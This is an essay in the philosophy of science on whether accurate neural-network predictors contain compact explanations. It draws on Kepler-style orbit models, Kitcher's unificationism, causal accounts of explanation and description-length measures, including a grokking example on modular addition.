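# Whether the predictive success of large learned models implies that they encode compact explanatory structure

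## What it would mean for a network to contain an explanation

Large neural networks learn to predict text, images and protein structures accurately by adjusting numbers to fit examples, and philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about what that accuracy reveals. A network may predict well because it contains compact explanatory structure, meaning a small set of internal rules or variables that it reuses to generate correct answers over a wide domain. Or it may hold a collection of partial rules, each right only for some inputs, and combine their outputs to produce an answer. On familiar cases, the two kinds of network can be impossible to tell apart from their outputs alone.

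In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which Johannes Kepler had used to discover that planets move in ellipses. Each system takes a date, given as the number of days since the first observation, and predicts the planet's longitude and latitude on the sky. The baseline system fits these two angles directly as functions of the date. The Keplerian system instead fits a few quantities that define an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. It places Mars on that ellipse using Kepler's rule that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, subtracts the Earth's position, and converts the resulting direction into longitude and latitude.

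The baseline and the Keplerian system both reproduce the recorded positions, but only the Keplerian system yields an orbit. The orbit's fitted eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, is about 0.096, compared with a modern value of about 0.093. Its period is 687.05 days, compared with about 687. The baseline contains no eccentricity, so obtaining one would require adding a model of the orbit.

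Freeborn wrote the ellipse, the central Sun and the area rule into the Keplerian system by hand, so training only picked one ellipse from a family he had already chosen. He concedes this, but replies that Kepler too searched among a restricted set of geometrical shapes. The data are also thin. There are only twelve oppositions (dates when Mars stands opposite the Sun) and ten further sightings, and he gives no error figures for dates held back from training. The example clearly shows the difference between a fitted curve and an orbit, but it gives no reason to think that a network would find the orbit without this structure built in.

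### Networks as surfaces of flat pieces

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input might be the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a small photograph, and the output the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The network computes the output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples, the training data. Researchers then measure the error on test data, which are examples not used in training. Predictive success usually means low error on test data from the same source as the training data.

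A network may be used on data that differs from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Freeborn describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, but showed it only even numbers. The network handled nearby even numbers correctly but gave nonsense for odd ones. It had fitted its examples without learning the rule "copy the input", even though few rules are shorter.

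The non-linear step is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The graph of a single unit has two flat pieces, one level and one sloped, that meet along a straight crease. Adding several such graphs gives a surface made of flat pieces. The next layer sets that surface to zero wherever it is negative, which adds new creases but leaves the surface flat between them. However many layers follow, the creases divide the input space into finitely many straight-sided regions, and within each region the network computes f(x) = Ax + b, with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. Conversely, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that every continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces has a ReLU network that reproduces it exactly.

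Taken literally, then, such a network is a set of flat patches fitted to data, and it is tempting to conclude that it cannot contain a rule. A very small network refutes this. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) gives the identity

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

For the inputs 3 and 5, the three terms are 3, 0 and 2, and the result is 5. This surface has two flat pieces and is correct for every pair of numbers.

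A network whose graph has many straight pieces need not contain many rules. Let h be the "hat" function, which climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and drops back to 0 at x = 1. A network can compute it with two units: h(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½). Each time the output is fed back into h, the number of peaks doubles. As *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains, applying h n times produces a graph with 2ⁿ straight pieces from only 2n units. Ten applications give 1,024 pieces from twenty units, while a network with a single layer would need 1,023 units to draw the same graph. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) describes the general mechanism. An early layer maps many separate neighbourhoods of the input onto the same intermediate values, so whatever the later layers compute from those values applies to all of those neighbourhoods.

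How compactly a network can represent the repeated hat depends on how size is measured. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's size by a particular norm of its weights. By that measure, the size needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds, whatever the network's depth, even when the network needs few units.

A more serious worry is that most of nature does not consist of flat pieces, so a network might fit the data without capturing the law. Freeborn answers that a faceted function can approximate a smooth one closely enough, over the relevant range, to preserve the relations that matter, and that scientists routinely accept models whose mathematical form differs from that of the thing they model. He trained a network of 4,481 parameters on the values, at 262,144 points in space, of a formula that defines a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. The surface he extracted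 from the network was faceted, but it was closed and connected and had exactly one hole, although the training data did not include the number of holes.

That answer depends on the phrase "over the range that matters". The baseline curve for Mars takes only the date as input and has finitely many straight segments, so its last segment continues in a straight line forever. Mars, seen from the Earth, keeps making loops, so past some date the curve must fail to reproduce them, however well it fits Brahe's records. An ellipse, by contrast, closes on itself and repeats. Every ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so their flatness can't distinguish the networks that contain an explanation from those that don't. The difference is whether a few shared quantities determine all the pieces, as the hat function does for its 1,024 segments, or training set each piece separately to suit the examples nearby.

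### Three meanings of "compact"

"Compact" can describe the data, the model or what a person learns from the model, and arguments about prediction and explanation often shift between these uses.

Applied to the data, "compact" means that the data have a short code. Someone with a good predictor of Mars's positions can transmit Brahe's table by sending the predictor and a list of small corrections, which may take fewer bits than the table itself. Applied to the trained model, "compact" means that the model has a short description. A network can always be described by listing its parameters, but the network for the repeated hat can also be described in one line as "apply h ten times". An explanation is compact for a person if they can state it, work with it and teach it to somebody else, as a schoolteacher can with Kepler's ellipse.

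A description can become shorter without explaining more. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, which shortens the book but teaches nobody anything about the planets. A network with billions of parameters may allow its data to be encoded in very few bits, not counting the bits needed to send the network, and still have no short description of its own. Even a short internal rule may be of no use to a reader, because the quantities a network computes with need not match the ones people use to describe the subject. Freeborn calls this mismatch symbolic misalignment.

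Queloz and Beckmann also suggest why people care so much about explanations simple enough to hold in mind. People have to show others that they can be trusted on a subject, often in a short conversation, and they have to pass what they know to pupils. Both needs favour a few principles that can be said aloud. A system trained only for accuracy faces neither pressure, so they expect it to drift towards what they call "opaque understanding", high predictive power in a form too complex to read. Their hypothesis concerns the origins of a human preference and does not establish how many rules a given network uses. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* makes a similar point with an example from neuroscience. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical impulse of a nerve cell with four variables, few enough for a scientist to run the model mentally, whereas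 an AI model can predict from internal machinery far too large for that.

### Explaining the network and explaining Mars

The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. A researcher may want to explain the network's behaviour or to find out whether the network contains an explanation of the world.

The baseline system finds the longitude for day 3,000 by selecting the segment that contains the date, multiplying by that segment's slope and adding its constant. This is a complete and exact explanation of the system's answer, but it doesn't mention the Sun. Conversely, a network might compute with something equivalent to Kepler's ellipse for years before any researcher found it among the parameters. The Transmitter describes neuroscientists who train one network on recordings of brain activity and then fit another model to that network to look for interpretable features, and remarks that science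 now needs "scientific models of our scientific models". Finding such features would explain the first network, but whether it also explained the brain would depend on what that network had learned.

According to Freeborn, to contain an explanation a network must have an internal model that tracks the property in question rather than merely memorising cases. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, must connect the terms of that model to things in the world. In the Mars example, the rule for turning dates into inputs is one such link. The network must also derive its predictions from the model, which excludes analysis that a researcher carries out afterwards. If a researcher uses an outside tool to recover an orbit from the network's internal activity, that is evidence that the information is present, but the recovery is not part of how the network predicts.

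Freeborn uses "the system" to mean the whole pipeline, including the fixed steps before and after the learned part. He can therefore credit the Keplerian version with some understanding of the orbit, though he calls this verdict debatable. If the question is what training puts into a network, only the fitted numbers count, because the ellipse was written by hand.

### From prediction to explanation, step by step

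The inference from good prediction to an explanation inside the network runs through several claims, which people often make all at once:

1. The network predicts new cases well, so it compresses the data.
2. It compresses the data, so it has captured real structure in whatever produced them.
3. It has captured real structure, so it works by a few rules that it uses again and again.
4. It works by a few rules, so people can read them, and they will go on holding when the data change.

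Each step needs its own support. The second can fail where the first succeeds. For example, a classifier of animal photographs can compress its training set by relying on backgrounds that are regular enough in that set but have little to do with the animals. The third step requires more than some kind of structure, since a model may capture many unrelated local regularities. This step matters most to philosophers who, like Philip Kitcher, think that explaining means deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of reasoning. The fourth step combines a claim about human readers with a claim about the network's reliability, and either could be true without the other.

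Those who accept the inference usually accept only part of it. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2002) defends the view that comprehension is compression, which he describes as "explaining many facts using few theoretical assumptions". In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts, and holds that a smaller program is a better theory. He adds that some program always exists, since one can just print the facts, so a program has value as a theory only insofar as it is shorter than the facts. He writes about scientific and mathematical theories and makes no claim about what a trained network contains.

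Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, applied this idea to networks in March 2023, when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. That claim covers the first two steps. He claimed much less about legibility, and in the same conversation he called researchers' understanding of their own models rudimentary. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 conversation with Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is in tension with the robustness promised in the fourth step.

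Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed a mathematical language for cause and effect, takes the opposing view. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that all the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting", though he admitted his surprise at how many problems curve fitting could solve. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, contrasts fitting data with interpreting them, which means using data to help work out the processes behind them. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, reports his later admission that he had overlooked the possibility that text can itself contain causal information, which a language model can then repeat. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own, and expected it to need prompting from scratch on a new problem with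 the same causal form. Freeborn lists other sceptics, who call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that mimic competence without grasping meaning.

Pearl's complaint is about causes, and compactness alone would not meet it. He wants a model that predicts what would happen if somebody intervened. Kepler's ellipse is very compact, but it does not predict how Mars would move if the Sun were heavier.

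## Explanation as unification, applied to neural networks

Newton's laws yield Kepler's ellipse and also cover cases that the ellipse does not. They predict, for example, that a planet with a 687-day orbit would take about 343 days to complete an orbit of the same size if its Sun were four times as heavy. The same laws account for the fall of a stone and the rise of the tides. Unificationist philosophers think Newton's theory is explanatory because it derives so much from so few principles. On their view, the number of rules matters to whether something is an explanation, so a neural network that predicts by using a great many unrelated rules would explain little, however accurate it is.

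### Fewer brute facts

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation was the most influential before unificationism, held that scientists explain an event by deriving it from premises that include at least one law of nature, so that anyone who knew the premises would have expected the event. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, objected that expecting something differs from understanding it. A falling barometer gives good grounds for expecting a storm but doesn't help anyone understand why storms happen. Friedman also rejected the idea that explaining means relating the strange to the familiar. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but don't know why they work, and physicists explain reflections in mirrors by electromagnetic waves, which are much less familiar.

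Friedman's own proposal starts from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From this a physicist can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which links a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the derivations stopped there, Friedman argued, science would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same assumption also yields Graham's law, on how fast gases diffuse, and explains how much heat gases need to warm up. Scientists then have to accept one fact without a reason instead of three. The laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies, which reduces the number of unexplained facts further. The facts that remain unexplained may be as strange as quantum mechanics, provided there are fewer of them.

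Laws are hard to count because anyone can join the gas laws, Kepler's laws and Galileo's law with "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman therefore asks whether each part of a law has its own evidence. One sentence is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not also sufficient for accepting the second. The conjunction splits into parts that scientists could accept separately, so it counts as several laws. A sentence that nobody can split in this way counts as one law, and Friedman calls it K-atomic, where K is the set of laws that scientists accept at the time.

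Write N(Δ) for the smallest number of K-atomic sentences that together say the same as a set of laws Δ. A law S reduces Δ if

N(Δ ∪ {S}) < N(Δ).

In Friedman's first version of the definition, S explains a law if the law is one of S's independently acceptable consequences and S reduces the set of those consequences. The laws of mechanics meet both conditions, but the long conjunction fails the second because adding it to its own parts does not change the number of independently acceptable laws.

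*Unification* (Votsis 2015) recounts Kitcher's 1976 counterexample to Friedman's account. Physicists explain how an ideal gas behaves when it expands without gaining or losing heat by combining the first law of thermodynamics with the Boyle–Charles law. This is a good explanation, but each premise has its own evidence, so their conjunction is not K-atomic and Friedman's conditions exclude it. Wesley Salmon later added that even Newton's law of gravitation splits into three laws, one for pairs of astronomical bodies, one for pairs of smaller bodies, and one for mixed pairs. Scientists could presumably accept each on separate evidence. If the standard example of a unifying law counts as three laws, counting the "laws" inside a neural network will be no easier.

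### Patterns of argument

Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, kept Friedman's idea but counted patterns of derivation instead of laws. He proposed that science advances understanding by showing people how to derive many phenomena with the same patterns. He developed the account at length in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989).

He defines a general argument pattern as a schematic argument together with filling instructions and a classification. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, which are sentences where dummy letters replace some of the non-logical words. For example, "The force on the stone is 5 newtons" becomes "The force on α is β". The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter. The classification identifies which sentences are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules of inference.

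Ducheyne, in *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification*, reports the pattern that Kitcher gave for Newton's treatment of a single body. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. The force on α is β.
2. α accelerates at the rate γ.
3. Force equals mass times acceleration.
4. So the mass of α, multiplied by γ, equals β.
5. δ = θ.

The letter α stands for the body, β for a formula that gives the force, γ for the acceleration, δ for the body's position and θ for a function of time. Lines 1 to 3 are premises, line 4 follows from them by substitution, and line 5 follows from line 4 by calculus.

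Suppose α is a stone of mass m dropped from 20 metres. The force is −mg, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Line 4 becomes m·d²x/dt² = −mg, and solving it gives x = 20 − 4.9t², so the stone lands after about two seconds. Now let α be a weight on a spring that is stretched by a distance A and released. The force is −kx, where k is the spring's stiffness, and line 5 becomes x = A cos(√(k/m)·t). The same five lines cover both cases. They also give Kepler's ellipse if β is the Sun's inverse-square force and a second coordinate is added.

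A set of patterns unifies more when it yields many conclusions (wide range), contains few patterns (which Kitcher calls paucity), and places tight conditions on whatever fills the patterns' blanks (stringency). Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, checks Newtonian mechanics against all three criteria. The theory covers planets, projectiles and tides, needs only the laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and allows only quantities such as masses, positions, velocities and forces in its blanks. A syllogism such as "All A are B, c is A, so c is B" applies to far more subjects, but it accepts any predicates and any name, so the arguments that fit it have little in common.

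A pattern can also be too stringent. If it fixes every word, only one argument fits it, and each fact needs a new pattern. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing the three criteria against one another, and he admits that some cases may have no determinate answer. Description length, which measures paucity in bits, is one way to make part of the comparison exact.

For Kitcher, a derivation counts as an explanation only if it belongs to the explanatory store, the set of derivations that best unifies everything scientists accept. He needs this condition to exclude derivations that cite something irrelevant. For example, a magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so Hempel's model would allow a derivation from this "law". Kitcher's store excludes the derivation because a pattern for ordinary salt covers the enchanted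 salt too. Kitcher also forbids using a pattern selectively, so anyone who accepts a derivation of Mars's path must also accept the derivation of Venus's path that fits the same pattern.

### Whether a classifier's complexity counts against it

In 2021 the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that complexity never makes a thing less explainable. A valid deduction from laws remains valid with ten million premises, and they found that length makes no difference in three other accounts of explanation either, including Salmon's causal one. Their example was a network that sorts breast tissue in mammograms by density, in some tests into four classes: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. They said one can explain why the network called an image "dense" by deducing that answer from the input values, a statement of how the weights turn them into an output, and the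 rule that the network reports the most probable class.

Prasetya pointed out that they had left out unificationism, under which complexity does matter. He applied its three criteria to the same network. The network does well on stringency, since only numbers that correspond to pixels may fill the blanks of its first layer, but badly on range, since it classifies only images of breast tissue. It also does badly on paucity. If the premises are the weights, a network with 17 convolutional layers has a huge number of them. The standard version of its architecture, ResNet-18, has about eleven million parameters. Prasetya adds that writing all the weights as one long conjunction would not help, for the same reason that a conjunction did not help with the gas laws.

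Prasetya's verdict on paucity holds unless all the weights follow from a smaller set of principles. For example, a layer that connects 113 units to 113 others has 12,769 weights, but if the weight in row j and column k is always cos(2πjk/113), one short formula gives all of them. We therefore can't tell how many premises a network needs by counting its parameters, and Prasetya gives no evidence that anyone had looked for a shorter set in this classifier. He also claims that AI systems in general do not work from small sets of principles, which goes well beyond one network that nobody had examined in this way. The question is empirical, and researchers have since found small trained networks that follow a single rule.

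Requiring the principles to yield the exact weights is also stricter than necessary. In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 7 and dividing its outgoing weights by 7 doesn't change the network's outputs, because ReLU(7z)/7 = ReLU(z). If training leaves a million units with a million arbitrary scale factors, no small set of principles will yield the exact weights, though the network may still compute something very simple. Unification requires a short set of principles that yields the network's answers by the same steps the network uses, regardless of how its weights are scaled.

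If the classifier used a short rule, it would meet the requirement of few patterns, but its range would still be narrow. Other networks have a wider range. A general-purpose language model answers questions about chemistry, law and programming, but it is unclear whether a few patterns or a great many produce those answers.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, made two replies. First, they granted that a long description of one network may unify little, but held that it still explains: "Unimpressive explanations are still explanations." Second, they argued that a derivation outside the best-unifying set still belongs to some set that unifies to a degree, which they think should satisfy a unificationist. This second reply is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's text, which requires a derivation to belong to the best set. It also readmits the enchanted salt derivation,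 which belongs to a set that unifies a little, so a unificationist who accepts it gives up the means of excluding irrelevant premises.

Their other reply was that unification is a property of theories, so critics should look for it in theories about networks, not in the explanation of a single output. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, figures in the analysis of many different networks, and decision trees can approximate many networks. The ResNet-18 architecture can classify breast tissue and also sort photographs into more than a thousand categories. These examples show some unity in the science of networks. But an architecture with new weights is a new network, so the architecture's many uses do not widen the range of any one network. And gradient descent would figure in every analysis even if each trained network were a collection of unrelated partial rules.

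### A rule, a lookup table and a monstrous hypothesis

Networks contain no sentences, so applying Kitcher's account to them means treating a pattern as a computation that has blanks and that the network uses repeatedly. Kitcher left room for this in a passage that Erasmus and Brunet quote, where he allowed that logical derivation might prove a "ham-fisted" way to express his idea. He also mentioned that the philosopher Paul Churchland had urged him to consider connectionist models, as people then called neural networks. The repeated hat function fits well because one computation, applied ten times, produces all 1,024 segments of the graph.

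A lookup table should be the opposite case, but Kitcher's criteria do not clearly exclude it. One pattern seems to cover the whole table: "The entry for α is β, so the answer for α is β." Kitcher discussed the same problem in theology, where one pattern can derive everything: God wants it to be so, and whatever God wants is so. He answered that such a pattern places no restriction on its conclusion, since any statement can fill the blank. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert objected, as Votsis reports, that a believer could hold that God's wishes concern only the weather. Only statements about the weather could then fill the blank, and Kitcher's rule would no longer exclude the pattern. A lookup table for breast density explains nothing, but the rule does not exclude it either, because only four labels can fill its last blank.

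For Votsis, a hypothesis is unified if evidence for one part supports the others. He calls a hypothesis "monstrous" if its parts lack this connection. An example is the true statement that 8497 is not a prime number, the far side of the Moon is not flat and Elizabeth I was crowned on a Sunday. Confirming any one of these claims gives no reason to believe the other two. Votsis defines two parts of a hypothesis as disconnected if they share no true or partly true consequences, if the truth of any consequence of one does not affect the probability of any consequence of the other, and if together they yield no basic fact that neither yields alone. The monstrousness of a hypothesis is the number of disconnected pairs of parts divided by the total number of pairs, added up over all the ways of dividing its content. Unification is roughly the inverse, except that parts which merely repeat each other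 do not increase it.

This criterion distinguishes a rule from a table when applied to the hypothesis that a predictor is right about each of 100 cases. Suppose a different clerk filled in each entry of a table, and each entry has a 90% chance of being right. After 99 correct answers, the chance that the last entry is right is still 90%. Now suppose the predictor is a single rule that is either right everywhere, with a 90% chance, or wrong everywhere. One correct answer then shows that the other 99 are right. If the predictor instead has ten separate rules of this kind, each covering ten cases, a correct answer shows that nine others are right and gives no information about the remaining 90. If we compare only single cases, which simplifies Votsis's measure, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs are disconnected for the ten rules, so their monstrousness is about 0.91. The table scores 1 and the single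 rule scores 0.

The separation depends on the assumption that the clerks worked independently. If one clerk had filled in the whole table, a run of correct entries would show that the clerk was careful, and that would support the unchecked entries. A network is like the table filled in by one clerk, because all its parts come from one training run. High accuracy on test photographs is therefore good evidence about further photographs of the same kind, even if the network holds hundreds of partial rules. A more telling test is whether success on one kind of case raises the probability of success on a very different kind. This test is hard to apply in practice, as Votsis acknowledges, because he defines his probabilities as the true frequencies or propensities of things in the world, which researchers can only estimate.

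### Shadows, harbours and causes

A predictor can unify well and still fail to explain. Suppose a network learns to infer the height of flagpoles from the length of their shadows and the elevation of the Sun, and inspection shows that it multiplies the shadow's length by the tangent of the elevation. This short rule holds for every upright object on level ground in sunlight, but a shadow does not explain why a pole is ten metres tall. The pole's height explains the shadow, even though the laws of light let us derive either from the other.

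Kitcher responds that people's sense of what depends on what comes from the explanatory ordering of their beliefs. Over generations, scientists settle on the patterns that unify best, and the community learns to see the conclusions of those patterns as depending on the premises. He argues that deriving heights from shadows unifies badly because objects in the dark have heights too. A pattern that derives an object's height from how the object came to be covers objects with and without shadows, so including the shadow pattern increases the number of patterns without adding conclusions.

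Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, concludes that no answer of this kind can succeed, because unifying power intrinsically cannot account for the direction of explanation. For example, the equations of Newtonian mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an astronomer can derive Mars's position today from its position and velocity next year, along with those of the other bodies. The backward pattern has the same range, paucity and stringency as the forward one, yet nobody thinks that Mars's position next year explains its position today.

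Victor Gijsbers argued in 2007 that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. The shadows count against sufficiency. So does "P, therefore P", a single pattern that derives every fact from itself, unless the demand for stringency excludes it. Ducheyne's study of Newton provides a possible case against necessity. To explain why the water at the harbour of Batsha, in what is now Vietnam, stays still on the day after the Moon crosses the equator, Newton supposed that two equal tides arrive by different channels, six hours apart, so that the high water of one cancels the low water of the other. The two channels are specific to that harbour, so other harbours need different explanations. Ducheyne concludes that Newton's explanation relies on causes rather than a standard argument pattern.

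A unificationist can answer that the blanks in a pattern are meant to be filled with local details. The theory of gravitation still yields the tides, and the channels determine how they arrive. But anyone who gives this answer concedes that the pattern alone would not have explained the still water, and that Newton had to add a particular causal story.

On Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining something means identifying the processes and mechanisms that produced it. This handles the flagpole case, since the pole causes the shadow by blocking light, and not the other way round. Kitcher objects that for general facts, the choice of mechanism already relies on unification. Chemists explain why noble gases are inert by citing their atoms' full outer shells, but every encounter between a noble gas and another substance has a long causal history, and these histories have many features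 in common. Kitcher argues that a general theory of chemical bonding is what singles out the shells. Salmon later treated a unified picture of the world and knowledge of its mechanisms as compatible benefits. Scientists often unify phenomena by finding that a few mechanisms are at work everywhere.

If Salmon's later view is right, compactness inside a network helps but is not enough for explanation. A researcher would have to show that the network reuses a few computations and that those computations correspond to whatever produces the phenomenon. The flagpole network reuses a few computations, but they do not correspond to what produces the phenomenon.

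### Whether scientists gain understanding from opaque networks

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can use a neural network to understand phenomena without understanding how the network works. She compared this to using a climate model that computes factorials. Scientists can learn about the climate from the model without knowing which routine computes the factorials, as long as the routine is correct. In her view, "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is what limits understanding.

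Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart rejected the comparison between a neural network and a factorial routine. Anyone can write down what a factorial is and check the routine against it. For a network that reads handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and nobody has a formula that gives the right label for each. According to Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, they also objected that Sullivan does not consider how-actually explanations, which describe what did produce a phenomenon, not merely what could have. One of Sullivan's examples is Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from health records. Its inputs probably include causes or signs of disease, but a doctor who sees its prediction does not yet know why the patient is ill.

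According to Beisbart, to understand why something happened, a scientist needs an explanation that is at least largely correct, has to accept it with good reason, and must be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the cause had been slightly different. He then considers a scientist who trains a network, runs it once and gets a correct prediction. The network's computation amounts to an argument with two premises, that the input has certain values and that the world turns such inputs into outputs as the function f describes. The conclusion is that the output will have certain values. Whether this explains the output depends on the premise about f, which may or may not break down into laws, causes or a unifying pattern, and the scientist has no way to tell.

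Beisbart's main example is a set of 32 networks that forecast global weather, with results only slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based model. The physics-based model uses the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which also apply to completely different systems. Its developers put those equations in, so they know it contains laws. Nobody has reason to expect the weather networks to work for other fluids. All networks share the form "input, f, output", but Beisbart considers that resemblance too superficial to count as unification.

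Some networks seem to contain a law. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and they had supplied Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He similarly argues that scientists can recognise a network's internal variables as explanatory only because they already know a good deal about the explanation.

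Beisbart does not deny that opaque models help. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger describe a machine-learning model of the Earth's temperature that reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influence on the climate. If the model tracks the climate accurately, and if changing that input leaves other causes alone, scientists can infer that human influence is part of the cause without looking inside the model. This identifies a causal factor but does not reveal the law or mechanism that connects it to the temperature. Sullivan is therefore right that opaque models can contribute to understanding, but Beisbart's argument shows that a successful prediction does not by itself provide an explanation.

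Beisbart considers whether success alone could show that a network contains one. If a network were right across an extremely broad range of cases, he writes, it would be plausible that it tracked the relevant laws or mechanisms, and it would also achieve unification. He has no objection in principle, but thinks present networks are too narrow for the argument to apply. For general-purpose language models, narrowness is no longer a convincing reason to set the argument aside. But breadth alone doesn't establish unification, because it is only one of Kitcher's three criteria, and a network could be right about a vast range of cases by using a vast number of patterns. For this reason Freeborn, who thinks current networks do understand parts of the world, expects them to unify only weakly.

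## Measuring what a network has learned by description length

Description length can measure, in bits, how well a model meets Kitcher's demand for few patterns. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. To apply it to a network, researchers compare the bits needed to send the examples directly with the bits needed to send the network plus whatever it fails to predict. If sending the network saves no bits, the network may have only stored its examples.

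### Why prediction is compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver use the same weather model, which gives each day a 3/4 chance of being dry and a 1/4 chance of rain. The sender wants to report "dry, rain". She divides the interval from 0 to 1 between the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so "dry" takes the part from 0 to 3/4. She divides that part the same way, and "rain" takes its last quarter, from 9/16 to 3/4. This interval is 3/16 wide, which is the probability of the whole report. She then sends enough binary digits to specify a range inside it. The digits 101 are enough, because every binary fraction that begins 0.101 lies between 5/8 and 3/4.

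This method is called arithmetic coding. Each binary digit halves the range of possible numbers, so picking out an interval of width p takes about −log₂ p digits. Here that is 2.4, which the sender rounds up to 3. She rounds only once per message, so in a long message the rounding adds almost nothing per outcome. The probabilities of the outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add, and each outcome with probability p adds −log₂ p bits to the message. An outcome that the model gave a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, and one that it gave 0.99 adds about 0.014 bits.

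A network that classifies pictures or predicts the next word outputs a probability for each possible answer. Standard training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the correct answers, where p is the probability the network gave to each. With base-2 logarithms, this loss is the average number of bits needed to encode a correct answer using the network's probabilities. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the same identity for language models, where the length of a text under arithmetic coding is the model's cross-entropy on that text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain that any compression program can also be turned into a predictor. If appending a letter to a text makes its compressed file ℓ bits longer, one can give that letter a probability of 2^(−ℓ).

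Prediction is therefore compression almost by definition, provided that the receiver already has the model. Otherwise the sender has to get the model to the receiver, and the method used can change the description length enormously.

### Two ways of paying for the model

Let the sender and the receiver both have the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, for instance a set of photographs, while only the sender has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. In a two-part code she first sends the network's parameters θ and then the labels, encoded with the network's probabilities:

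L(two-part) = L(θ) + Σᵢ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

L(θ) is the number of bits used to encode the parameters. It penalises models that merely store the data. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lookup table, which reduces the bits needed for the labels to zero but itself takes as many bits as the labels did.

A prequential code sends no parameters. The two parties agree beforehand on an architecture, its starting weights and a training procedure, including any random choices. The sender encodes the first label with the untrained network. The receiver decodes it, and both of them train their copies of the network on that example. She encodes the second label with the updated network, and they continue in this way to the end, always holding identical copies. The total is

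L(prequential) = Σᵢ −log₂ p_θᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the parameters after training on the first i − 1 examples. In practice, researchers retrain after blocks of examples rather than after each one, and send the first block without a model. The sender pays for every label before the network has trained on it, so memorising past labels saves nothing unless it helps with later ones.

### The table of sums modulo 113

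Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each is one of 113 numbers and costs log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits, so the whole list costs about 87,000 bits. A line of Python gives the same list:

`print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])`

It has 58 characters, which take 464 bits at eight bits each.

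In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of this table. It learned to fill in nearly all the rest. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 weights, or 7.3 million bits at 32 bits per weight. The network's final loss is so low that encoding all 12,769 answers with its help would take less than a hundredth of a bit, so the weights account for almost the entire two-part code. By that measure, the network is 83 times longer than the list it replaces.

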